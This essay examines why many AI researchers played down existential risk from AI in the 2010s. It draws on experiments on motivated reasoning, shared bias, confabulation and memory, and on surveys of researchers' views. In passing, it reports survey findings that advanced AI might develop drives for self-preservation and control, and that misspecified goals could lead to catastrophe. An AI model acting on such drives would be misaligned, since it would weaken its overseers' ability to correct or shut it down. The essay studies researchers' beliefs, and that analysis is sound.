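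In one of her own experiments, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. The heavy consumers may have had honest reasons for thinking caffeine safe, and not just a wish that it were. But men presumably had the same information about caffeine, and heavy consumers among them, who were not threatened by the claimed risk, were no more sceptical than light ones. Among the women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

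In a better-known experiment from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side criticised the methods of the study it disliked, for example by saying that the sample was too small. Afterwards the two sides' views were further apart.

Kunda notes that after reading a single study in this experiment, participants on both sides moved towards its conclusion, even when it was unwelcome. They rejected unwelcome evidence only after the experimenters gave them a list of possible criticisms. Any AI researcher in 2015 who wanted to reject the argument for existential risk could similarly use the objections that Ng, Etzioni and LeCun had been giving to reporters.

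The capital punishment experiment doesn't fully separate wishes from beliefs, since someone with good reasons for an opinion may reasonably suspect a study that contradicts it. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, avoided this problem by deciding at random what people would wish for. Participants could win a bonus for correctly identifying which of two patterns was on a screen, for instance one leaning left or one leaning right. When one of the two patterns appeared, an electric shock or a loss of money followed a third of the time, whatever the participant answered. Nobody could gain anything by misreading that pattern, yet over the first four experiments people correctly identified 78.1 percent of the harmless patterns and only 69.8 percent of the threatening ones.

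The gap was wider when the pattern was hard to make out. Raising the bonus, by as much as 200 times, reduced the bias only in a task where people could improve their answers by taking longer, such as counting dots. In 2015 the danger from AI was very unclear, and thinking about it for longer would not have settled the question. If these results carry over to scientists' beliefs about their own field, researchers had plenty of room for wishful thinking, and a sincere desire to be accurate would have done little to prevent it. But judging dots on a screen is very different from judging a field one has built a career in.

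### Telling a motive from an honest mistake

Outside the laboratory, people's wishes are not randomly assigned. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people usually already believe what they want to be true, so a wish and an honest opinion lead to the same behaviour. They consider a threat to a person's identity or self-image the most likely trigger for motivated reasoning, and Bengio says he faced such a threat. That shows he had a motive, but he could still have been honestly mistaken.

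The caffeine experiment suggests looking for people who knew what AI researchers knew but had less to lose. Hofstadter comes closest. He had no professional stake in deep learning and still thought human-level AI was very far off, so an honest person could evidently reach that view without a professional motive. He did have a different motive, though, because he wanted a mind like Chopin's to be hard to copy. The Google engineers who heard him in 2014 are better evidence for motivated reasoning. Several were calm even though they expected human-level AI sooner than he did, so they couldn't have been calm because they thought it was far off. But they may have expected people to be able to control it.

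Another way to test for motivated reasoning is to change the order in which people learn things. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) reason that someone who thinks well should reach the same conclusion whichever fact comes first. In their first study, participants read about American ballot proposals and learned, either before or after the other information, which party's politicians supported them. The order made no detectable difference. In the second study, the experimenters randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12 percent when participants knew their side from the start.

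So having to argue for a side may bias people more than merely being on it. If that is true of scientists, motivated reasoning was probably stronger among the few who debated AI risk in public, such as LeCun and Ng, than among the thousands who just did their work. A similar test for AI would compare researchers who heard the argument for existential risk before they committed to the field with those who heard it afterwards. It would be hard to do well, because people who found the argument convincing early may have gone into AI safety or avoided AI altogether.

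### A bias that a whole profession shares

If everyone in a profession has the same thing to lose, they can all be biased in the same direction without following one another. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident, over which one person was suing another for $100,000. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the plaintiffs guessed almost $22,000 more than the defendants did.

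The plaintiffs didn't need to hear from one another to lean this way. But someone who polled only the plaintiffs would have found them agreeing that the case was strong, and might have thought a few had persuaded the rest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment and got largely the same results. Professional training may not help much, since Babcock and colleagues cite research suggesting that experienced negotiators and trial lawyers have the same bias.

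A shared bias looks like a cascade from outside, but people who share a bias may not correct their mistake by comparing evidence. Take the earlier example, in which the true answer is yes and each person's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. If a hundred people in a cascade showed one another their evidence, they would find about 70 pieces for yes and 30 for no, and would correct themselves. Suppose instead that nobody copies anybody, but everyone hopes the answer is no and therefore misreads half of the evidence for yes as evidence for no. The hundred people will then report about 35 pieces for yes and 65 for no, so comparing evidence will make them surer of the wrong answer.

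One new piece of public evidence can break a cascade, but people with a shared bias will look for faults in it. They are likely to go on agreeing until the evidence is too clear to explain away or until they have less to lose. Babcock and colleagues reduced the bias another way, by asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses shrank to less than $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had only told students about the bias, which made no difference. The students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

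A shared bias would help explain why AlphaGo and GPT-3 changed so few minds, which a simple cascade doesn't explain. It may also help explain when Hinton changed his mind. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75, his age when he left Google, so by 2023 he had less of a career to protect than most of his colleagues. But Bengio, who was still in his fifties, changed his mind in the same few months.

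This explanation is weak because AI researchers did not all have the same interests. Bengio found the danger painful to think about because it threatened his idea of his work. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI talked about it openly while they raised money and hired people, and Ng now accuses companies of exaggerating it for profit. If the profession's interests can explain both why people play the danger down and why they play it up, they don't explain either very well. Interests may still explain the views of particular groups, such as university scientists who thought of their work as harmless.

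### The motives of people who changed their minds

Critics can make the same charge against the converts. Someone who warns the world about his own invention gets a lot of attention and looks conscientious. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, writes that Hinton has "cast himself as an Oppenheimer-like figure". But journalists have made the comparison just as readily, and Lazarus wrote of an "Oppenheimer-style U-turn" in May 2023. Landymore also reports a complaint from Alex Reisner of The Atlantic that Bengio talks about catastrophes years away but not about today's fake videos and chatbot-related mental health problems.

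A harsher critic could add that pride in one's work doesn't always encourage calm. A scientist who wants to think his life's work important may find it more flattering, and so easier, to believe that he helped create the most dangerous technology in history than that he achieved a modest engineering success.

Still, a wish for attention is a poor explanation of why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. Both were already famous and could give as many interviews as they liked. Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than it seemed, since he was about to retire anyway, but both men had to accept that the research they had spent decades on might prove disastrous. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking when people stood to lose money but not when they stood to gain it. If that applies here, the fear of losing a comfortable view of their careers would influence them more than the hope of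 admiration.

Hinton's and Bengio's motives have changed since 2023. Much of the public now knows both men for their warnings, and Bengio runs a nonprofit that would have much less reason to exist if the danger were small. They also often argue their case in public, which biased the participants in Little and Nunnari's second study. They would be embarrassed if the danger proved imaginary, as LeCun and Ng would if it proved real. Changing their minds went against their interests, so it is better evidence of honest thinking than their refusal to change back.

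Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people judge risks, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. He warns that people who notice it only in those who disagree with them may be doing it themselves. In his essay, Bengio similarly asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty. The results from students in the lawsuit experiment suggest that knowing about the bias will not help much, but that writing down the weaknesses of one's own case might. Bengio's FAQ partly does this by giving a sceptic's objections at length, although he wrote it to answer them.

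## Whether private opinion matched public statements in the 2010s

Researchers who later changed their minds about AI risk may misremember what they once thought, and critics can only guess at their motives. Surveys from the time avoid both problems. Between 2012 and 2016, two teams asked AI researchers how dangerous advanced AI would be, and promised to keep the answers anonymous or confidential. Researchers who hid concerns from colleagues had little reason to hide them in these surveys, so if many were doing so, the answers should show clearly more concern than researchers expressed in public.

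The surveys can therefore test for reputational herding and pluralistic ignorance, but not for a cascade or wishful thinking, because people affected by either of the last two would say the same thing in a survey as to reporters.

### The most-cited researchers in 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey conducted from late 2012 to 2013. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people, and 170 replied. Of these, 115 had attended conferences that the two had organised or hosted on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, so they were unusually interested in the subject. Another 26 belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The remaining 29, who came from a list of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, are the closest match to the eminent researchers whom reporters were quoting.

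The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040, and the median among the most-cited authors was 2050. Respondents then had to assume such AI would exist one day and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave the worst outcome 18 percent, while the most-cited authors gave it 8 percent and "on balance bad" 13 percent.

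An average of 8 percent doesn't mean that most of the 29 were worried about catastrophe, since 26 answers of 3 percent and three of 50 percent would produce the same average. But more than half of them saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out to Etzioni, so general unease was fairly common among them.

People who thought the subject was nonsense may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out how much this mattered, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited list, and pressed them to respond, but only three did. The two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's median. This is mildly reassuring, but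 the views of the other 25 remain unknown.

Some researchers were also concerned long before the issue drew publicity. In 1972, the year Hinton began graduate school, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

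### A real problem that could wait

The best evidence from the 2010s is a survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran in May and June 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation did not mention the topic, so people could not choose whether to take part based on their interest in it. The survey team paid participants, and 352 people (21 percent) replied.

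The survey used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which now required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45, or by about 2061. Respondents gave a median 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction.

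The 5 percent estimate is compatible with Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars, because it has no deadline and assumes that the AI exists. Ng had not ruled out evil AI in the distant future, so he could have given the same answer without contradicting what he had told reporters. The typical answers also imply a small risk in the near future. A 10 percent chance that the AI arrives within nine years, multiplied by a 5 percent chance of disaster, comes to 0.5 percent. A 50 percent chance that it arrives within 45 years gives 2.5 percent.

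Three further questions were closer to researchers' public debate. Respondents read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, then said whether it described an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem at the time, and how hard it was compared with other problems in the field.

| Question | Answers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%; not important 19%; moderately important 31%; important 34%; among the most important in the field 5% |
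| How valuable is work on it now? | Much less than on other problems 22%; less 41%; as valuable 28%; more 7%; much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it? | Much easier than other problems 7%; easier 19%; as hard 42%; harder 23%; much harder 10% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other things. Only 8 percent put it ahead of other work, so Etzioni was about right to call worrying now about superintelligence a fringe argument among AI scientists, if he meant that few of them wanted to prioritize it. But anyone who took him to mean that few AI scientists thought there was a problem at all was badly misled.

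The answers about value are strong evidence against reputational herding. Respondents' colleagues could not see their answers, and most respondents still said the problem could wait. They evidently believed it, whether they had worked it out for themselves or picked it up from others.

### How far to trust the 2016 answers

Nearly four in five of the 1,634 people invited did not reply. If the replies about Russell's argument are typical of the 352 respondents, and every non-respondent would have dismissed the argument, only about 15 percent of those invited thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. If every non-respondent would have accepted it, the figure is 94 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but any estimate between them depends heavily on how similar the non-respondents' views were to the respondents'.

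Grace and colleagues used public information to compare respondents with a sample of non-respondents and judged the differences to be small, though some were not trivial. Respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, against 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for non-respondents. The survey therefore describes somewhat junior researchers better than it describes the senior ones who spoke for the field. Among respondents, however, neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon people expected high-level machine intelligence.

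The wording mattered even more. The organisers asked some participants when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is logically almost the same as asking about every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years for occupations, compared with 45 years for tasks. A gap that large between such similar questions suggests that respondents did not have settled views. A third said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when such AI would arrive, so many of them were probably forming an opinion as they filled in the form.

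The 5 percent may not be a firm estimate, for the same reason. Someone who has never considered whether AI could cause human extinction, but does not want to call it impossible, may well write down a small round number. Such an answer would fit the inattention that Hinton and Carlini describe, rather than reflect a hidden doubt or a considered judgment.

### Whether sceptics and worriers really disagreed

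Scott Alexander had argued a year earlier that the press was exaggerating the dispute. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* he complained that articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, and that when he read what those sceptics said, he found little that the other side would reject. By his account, both sides thought that a few bright people should start preliminary work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. The sceptics put more emphasis on the second point.

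Alexander had some good evidence for this. Eric Horvitz, whom reporters often presented as a sceptic, had told NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify "investing time and effort to be proactive" even if the chance of such scenarios was low. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, the departing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had said they expected human-level AI significantly later than the researchers in Bostrom's own survey did, so the worriers were not simply expecting AI sooner. Alexander concluded that the two sides disagreed mainly about when to start preparing.

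The 2016 survey supports Alexander on the first point, because most researchers accepted that Russell's problem was real. Nearly half also wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, though the survey defined this broadly enough to appeal to someone who cared only about making present systems more reliable. But the remaining disagreement was larger than Alexander's summary suggests. If one side thinks work on the problem should start now and 63 percent of the field thinks other work is more valuable, very little work on the problem will get done. Alexander also admitted that he had seen less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers understood that machine intelligence could jump suddenly, leaving no time to prepare.

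He also quoted a 2013 post in which LeCun wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades" and had to be stopped. A researcher who feared another collapse in funding had a reason to sound calmer in public than in private. LeCun's public and private views seem to have been much the same, but others may have softened their public statements for this reason.

The main evidence that senior people privately took the issue seriously is Russell's remark about what they were "privately thinking". The surveys fit fairly well with this. The most-cited authors gave bad or extremely bad outcomes a combined probability of 21 percent on average, which people who found the subject ridiculous would not do. Russell also said these senior people thought that the sooner the field took the issue seriously, the better. That fits less well, since so few respondents in 2016 thought the problem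 deserved priority at the time. Russell was probably accurate about the people who confided in him, but they were not typical.

Hofstadter's speech to the Google engineers shows that private concern existed, and Krueger thought in 2016 that Bengio's views had shifted in their conversations. Russell describes inattention in earlier years rather than concealment. In Quanta Magazine's *Stuart Russell on the Future of A.I*, he says he put a section called "What if we do succeed?" into the 1994 edition of his textbook because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much". He supposed that success had seemed too far away.

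When the 2016 results came out, Alexander found them harder to explain than he might have expected. On his blog, Slate Star Codex, he noted that about half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of better-than-human AI within ten years. By his estimate, some 40 percent thought it more likely than not that AI would then rapidly improve itself, and 70 percent accepted Russell's point. If these opinions were unrelated, about 14 percent of researchers held all three (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7), yet only 5 percent ranked the problem among the most important in the field. He wondered whether the others had granted every step of the argument and then shrunk from acting on it because it would "make me look really weird". (He also disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.)

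Fear of looking weird is a possible explanation, but it should have had little effect on answers to a confidential survey. The calculation also treats anyone who gave a 10 percent chance of AI within ten years as believing it was coming soon, and many people would reasonably leave a problem with those odds to somebody else. Some respondents may have shared Aaronson's old objection that nobody knew how to make progress on AI safety. But only a third thought the problem was harder than other problems in the field, so most of those who wanted to wait probably just thought it was too early.

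### What changed by 2022 and 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated most of the questions in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and again in October 2023, after Hinton and Bengio had spoken out about AI risk.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines beat people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
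| Even chance that machines can do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, many more researchers came to favour safety research, although their forecast for when machines would beat people at every task hardly changed. Over the next year they brought that forecast forward by 13 years, with little change in their support for safety research. Most of the rise in support came before either Hinton or Bengio had changed his mind. If ordinary researchers had been waiting for the two men's permission to express concern, the big rise should have come in the second period.

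The events of 2023 could have changed how dangerous researchers thought AI was without changing the steady 5 percent. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, so someone who decided only that it was coming sooner, much as Hinton did, would have no reason to answer differently.

Other measures of concern fell between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome dropped from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more dropped from 48 to 38 percent. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. A separate 2019 survey of people who had published at the original two conferences found a median of only 2 percent. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but there is no sign that many researchers followed Hinton in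 becoming more worried.

Russell's argument gained support. The share of respondents who chose one of the top two of five answers on how important his problem was rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 54 percent in 2023. Respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. Grace and colleagues also asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", only slightly fewer than in 2022. Many researchers were still sincerely unimpressed by the people who worried, even after those people included two Turing Award winners.

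### What researchers thought their colleagues thought

None of these questions tests directly for pluralistic ignorance, which depends on what people believe about one another's views. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and then asked them to guess what share of their colleagues agreed. If researchers were hiding concern from one another, they should have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with the statements about danger.

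| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding human-level AI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
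| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| Most research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |

The guesses about colleagues' views on catastrophe and on the importance of human-level AI were almost exactly right. The same people greatly overestimated how many colleagues had faith in scaling and underestimated how many thought most of the field's research was dubious, which shows that the method can detect misjudgments. They also underestimated how many expected AI to transform society, so there was some hidden agreement about the size of the change, but not about the danger.

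An accurate average can hide large individual errors. Respondents chose among five bands, such as 20 to 40 percent, and over the whole survey their guesses missed by about 20 points on average. Some must have underestimated the support for their own view, while others overestimated it. People with no idea also tend to guess near the middle, so pure guesswork would have come close to 58 percent on human-level AI, which makes that match less impressive. The result on catastrophe is more robust, because even if a quarter of respondents had guessed at random and averaged 50 percent, the other three quarters would have averaged about 33 percent, only three points too low.

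The survey's sample was small and unrepresentative. Its 327 respondents had each recently published at least two papers in the field, and they made up about 5 percent of those eligible. Of these respondents, 58 percent lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter. If worried people were more likely to take part, the true level of concern in the field was below 36 percent and the guesses were too high, which would be the opposite of pluralistic ignorance.

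In a longer version of the paper, Michael and colleagues (2022) report that the statement about catastrophe drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents said that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. But "plausible" is weak, and a person could agree while thinking the chance was 1 percent. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the organisers adds that people had very different catastrophes in mind, including an unreliable system that sets off weapons by mistake. The 36 percent who agreed therefore include people who were thinking of something other than loss of control to a superhuman machine. Michael and colleagues also warn that answers may partly signal which camp a person belongs to, but this should affect the guesses as well as the opinions.

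One reader of the organiser's summary replied that they had expected fewer researchers to take human-level AI seriously or to consider it potentially catastrophic. Outsiders who judged the field by its public statements could evidently underestimate how worried researchers were, even when insiders did not.

The test's main limitation is its timing. By mid-2022 researchers had been arguing about existential risk for years, and anyone could look up the results of the 2016 survey. In 2015 a young researcher had little to go on except what senior people told reporters, and may well have underestimated how many colleagues were concerned. The test makes it unlikely that pluralistic ignorance was holding back concern just before Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, but it can't establish what happened in 2015.

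### What researchers know and what they worry about most

If most researchers were sincere when they said the danger could wait, they may still have known little about the case against waiting. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers about this. One of the terms he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the tendency behind Hinton's argument about subgoals, which would also lead machines to protect themselves. Of those surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which does not match the detailed results.)

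The people who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity may not be a cause at all, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and about a tenth of the sample did safety research for a living. Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. Just over half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, including many who cannot have known the term for this.

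Field also had each participant read one of four short passages. Some read a passage by Russell, and others read a news article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. If people dismissed the argument mainly because they did not know it, Russell's passage should have had more effect. But only 87 people, split among the four passages, continued past the reading, and a few paragraphs may not change an opinion that someone has held for years.

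The sample was self-selected, with a response rate of about 10 percent, and the survey came out of an AI safety fellowship. Even so, 42 percent agreed that human-level AI (defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists) was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Ng's 2015 reason was still popular almost ten years later. But 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some people must have agreed with both.

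A much larger survey from the summer of 2024 seems to give a different picture. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Another 4 percent gave answers the team classed as "alignment and control", some of which may describe the same fear. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

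O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent as evidence that existential risk gets too much attention. They describe the surveys by Grace's team as the work of an organisation focused on existential risk, and criticise them for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction as if they had special knowledge of the future. The criticism is partly fair, because someone asked about extinction may give it a few percent without having worried about it before or worrying about it afterwards. An open question avoids this, but it allows only one answer. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction in the distant future can still honestly name fake news because they think it is nearly certain next year.

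The 2023 survey let people express more than one worry by asking how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Misinformation again ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But more than 30 percent said the same of each of the other scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because people did not set its goals correctly.

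## How far people can be trusted on why they once believed something

The surveys recorded what AI researchers believed about the danger, but not how they had come to believe it. The main source for that is what researchers later said about themselves. Psychologists have tested such explanations by secretly influencing people's choices or opinions and then asking them for their reasons.

### Naming the wrong cause

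In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, made students more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Eight such hints doubled the average share of expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students still remembered the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a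 third agreed. But for some answers, far more students agreed than the hints could have affected.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour usually do not observe what went on in their minds. They infer a plausible cause and report that, much as an outsider would. Philosophers and psychologists call this confabulation, and *Stranger than Fiction* explains that people who do it do not intend to deceive.

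A plausible guess can be right, of course. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers' reports of how these facts had affected their opinion of her intelligence matched the real effects closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Their reports of what had made them like her did not match at all (−0.31). People who had never seen the file, and heard only a summary of the facts, did about equally well on intelligence and equally badly on liking. (Critics later reanalysed the experiment and found signs that the readers did have some insight into their own judgments.)

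Scientists are trained to base their opinions on evidence, so evidence is the explanation most likely to occur to them for a past opinion, whatever the real cause was. Wanting to appear rational also makes them more likely to cite evidence. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately asked people about topics such as stockings, where nobody's self-esteem was at stake, and people still gave mistaken explanations. A researcher explaining why he spent decades on a technology he now thinks could kill everyone has much more reason to prefer a flattering answer.

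Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A recent study found much better self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose 100 times between two homes or two films that differed in nine ways, such as size and traffic noise for the homes. Afterwards people said how much each feature had counted. The team compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices, and found average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights clearly less well than that person did. When the team asked 147 decision scientists to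 predict the correlation for homes, they expected only 0.44.

So people can know a good deal about their own decisions. But the participants in this study knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, had every relevant feature in front of them, and answered straight afterwards. Bengio had none of these advantages when he explained in 2023 why he had been calm in 2015. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the real influences and substitute plausible ones.

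### Influence that people do not notice

People seem to be particularly bad at noticing the influence of others, which the study of homes and films did not test. For *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), Nolan, Schultz and colleagues asked 810 Californians by telephone how important four reasons were in their decisions to save energy. They rated protecting the environment highest and the fact that many other people were saving energy lowest, at an average of 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 4. Yet their own efforts to save energy correlated much more strongly with how often they thought their neighbours tried to save it (0.45) than with how much they thought saving it protected the environment (0.06) or saved money (0.03).

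That correlation could arise without any influence, if people who save energy assume that their neighbours do too. The team therefore ran an experiment in San Marcos, California, leaving notices on people's doors and reading their electricity meters. Some notices appealed to the environment, social responsibility or the household budget, some gave only information, and some said that most people in the community were already saving energy. In the following weeks, homes that received the message about neighbours used an average of 13.0 kilowatt-hours a day, after adjustment for earlier use, while the others averaged 14.2. Of the five groups, the households that received this message rated their notices as the least motivating.

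The result is suggestive but not very strong. Only 46 of the 271 homes in the analysis had received the message about neighbours, their rating was not significantly lower than every other group's, and a month later the difference in electricity use was no longer statistically significant. But other research supports it. Latané and Darley, who ran the experiment with the smoke-filled room, asked participants in their studies of emergencies whether the presence of others had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson quote them as saying they asked "every way we knew how", and that people always denied it.

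People may find conformity easier to see in others than in themselves. In a 2007 study by Emily Pronin and her colleagues, Princeton students rated themselves much less likely to conform than the average Princeton student. That study had only 40 participants, all from one prestigious university, so Plowman set out to repeat it in *Do People Really Think They Are Alone In A Crowd Of Sheep?* (2025). Hinton and Bengio fit the pattern, since both have described the pressure to keep quiet only as affecting their colleagues or people in general.

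This research suggests that if researchers dismissed existential risk because others did, most of them would now explain their dismissal without mentioning that influence or meaning to deceive anyone. Their accounts would therefore hide an information cascade. They would be less likely to hide reputational herding, because people who kept quiet on purpose would probably remember doing so.

The comparison with saving energy is imperfect, however. A notice on a door describes the neighbours' behaviour but not their reasons, whereas AI researchers usually heard arguments along with opinions. Researchers are also not always ashamed to defer to others. Ng cited his colleagues' views in 2015, and Norvig wrote openly that he trusted Kurzweil's forecasts over his own.

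### Misremembering the old opinion

People can also be wrong about what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of sending children to schools in other neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. A week or two later, the students met in groups of three who shared a view on busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, took the other side, using persuasive arguments prepared in advance.

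The students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it turned against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered their answers well, but those who had changed their minds remembered answers close to their new opinions. The former supporters even recalled being more opposed to busing than the former opponents did. None of the students said the discussion had changed their mind, and most said it had broadened their awareness of the issue or supported what they already thought.

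Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a similar error without any group pressure. In their first experiment, 128 university students gave firm opinions on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks later, they read an article for or against it. Students whose article contradicted their view were more likely to change it, and those who changed tended to remember their old view as closer to the new one than it had been.

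Someone who makes this mistake about AI would say, "I was always worried about this." Hinton and Bengio instead say they used to dismiss the risk. Their old interviews would contradict them if they claimed otherwise, but a theory by the psychologist Michael Ross, which Wolfe and Williams also discuss, may explain it too. Ross thought people work out their earlier opinions by starting from their present ones and estimating how much they are likely to have changed. The students assumed they had not changed. Someone who is famous for changing his mind will assume he changed a lot, and may exaggerate the difference. That could be why Hinton has been too hard on himself about how late he recognised the risk.

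Less prominent researchers probably make the students' mistake more often, because they have no interviews from 2015 to check their memories against. Some of the growth in support for AI safety research between 2016 and 2022 may have come from new people entering the field. But some researchers already in it may have changed their minds without noticing, and they would not call themselves converts or be able to explain why they changed.

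### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had supposedly ended. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes one of these events, an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that could have ended in victory for either side or in a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and told a fifth group no outcome. People who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely than the fifth group did, even when it was false. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

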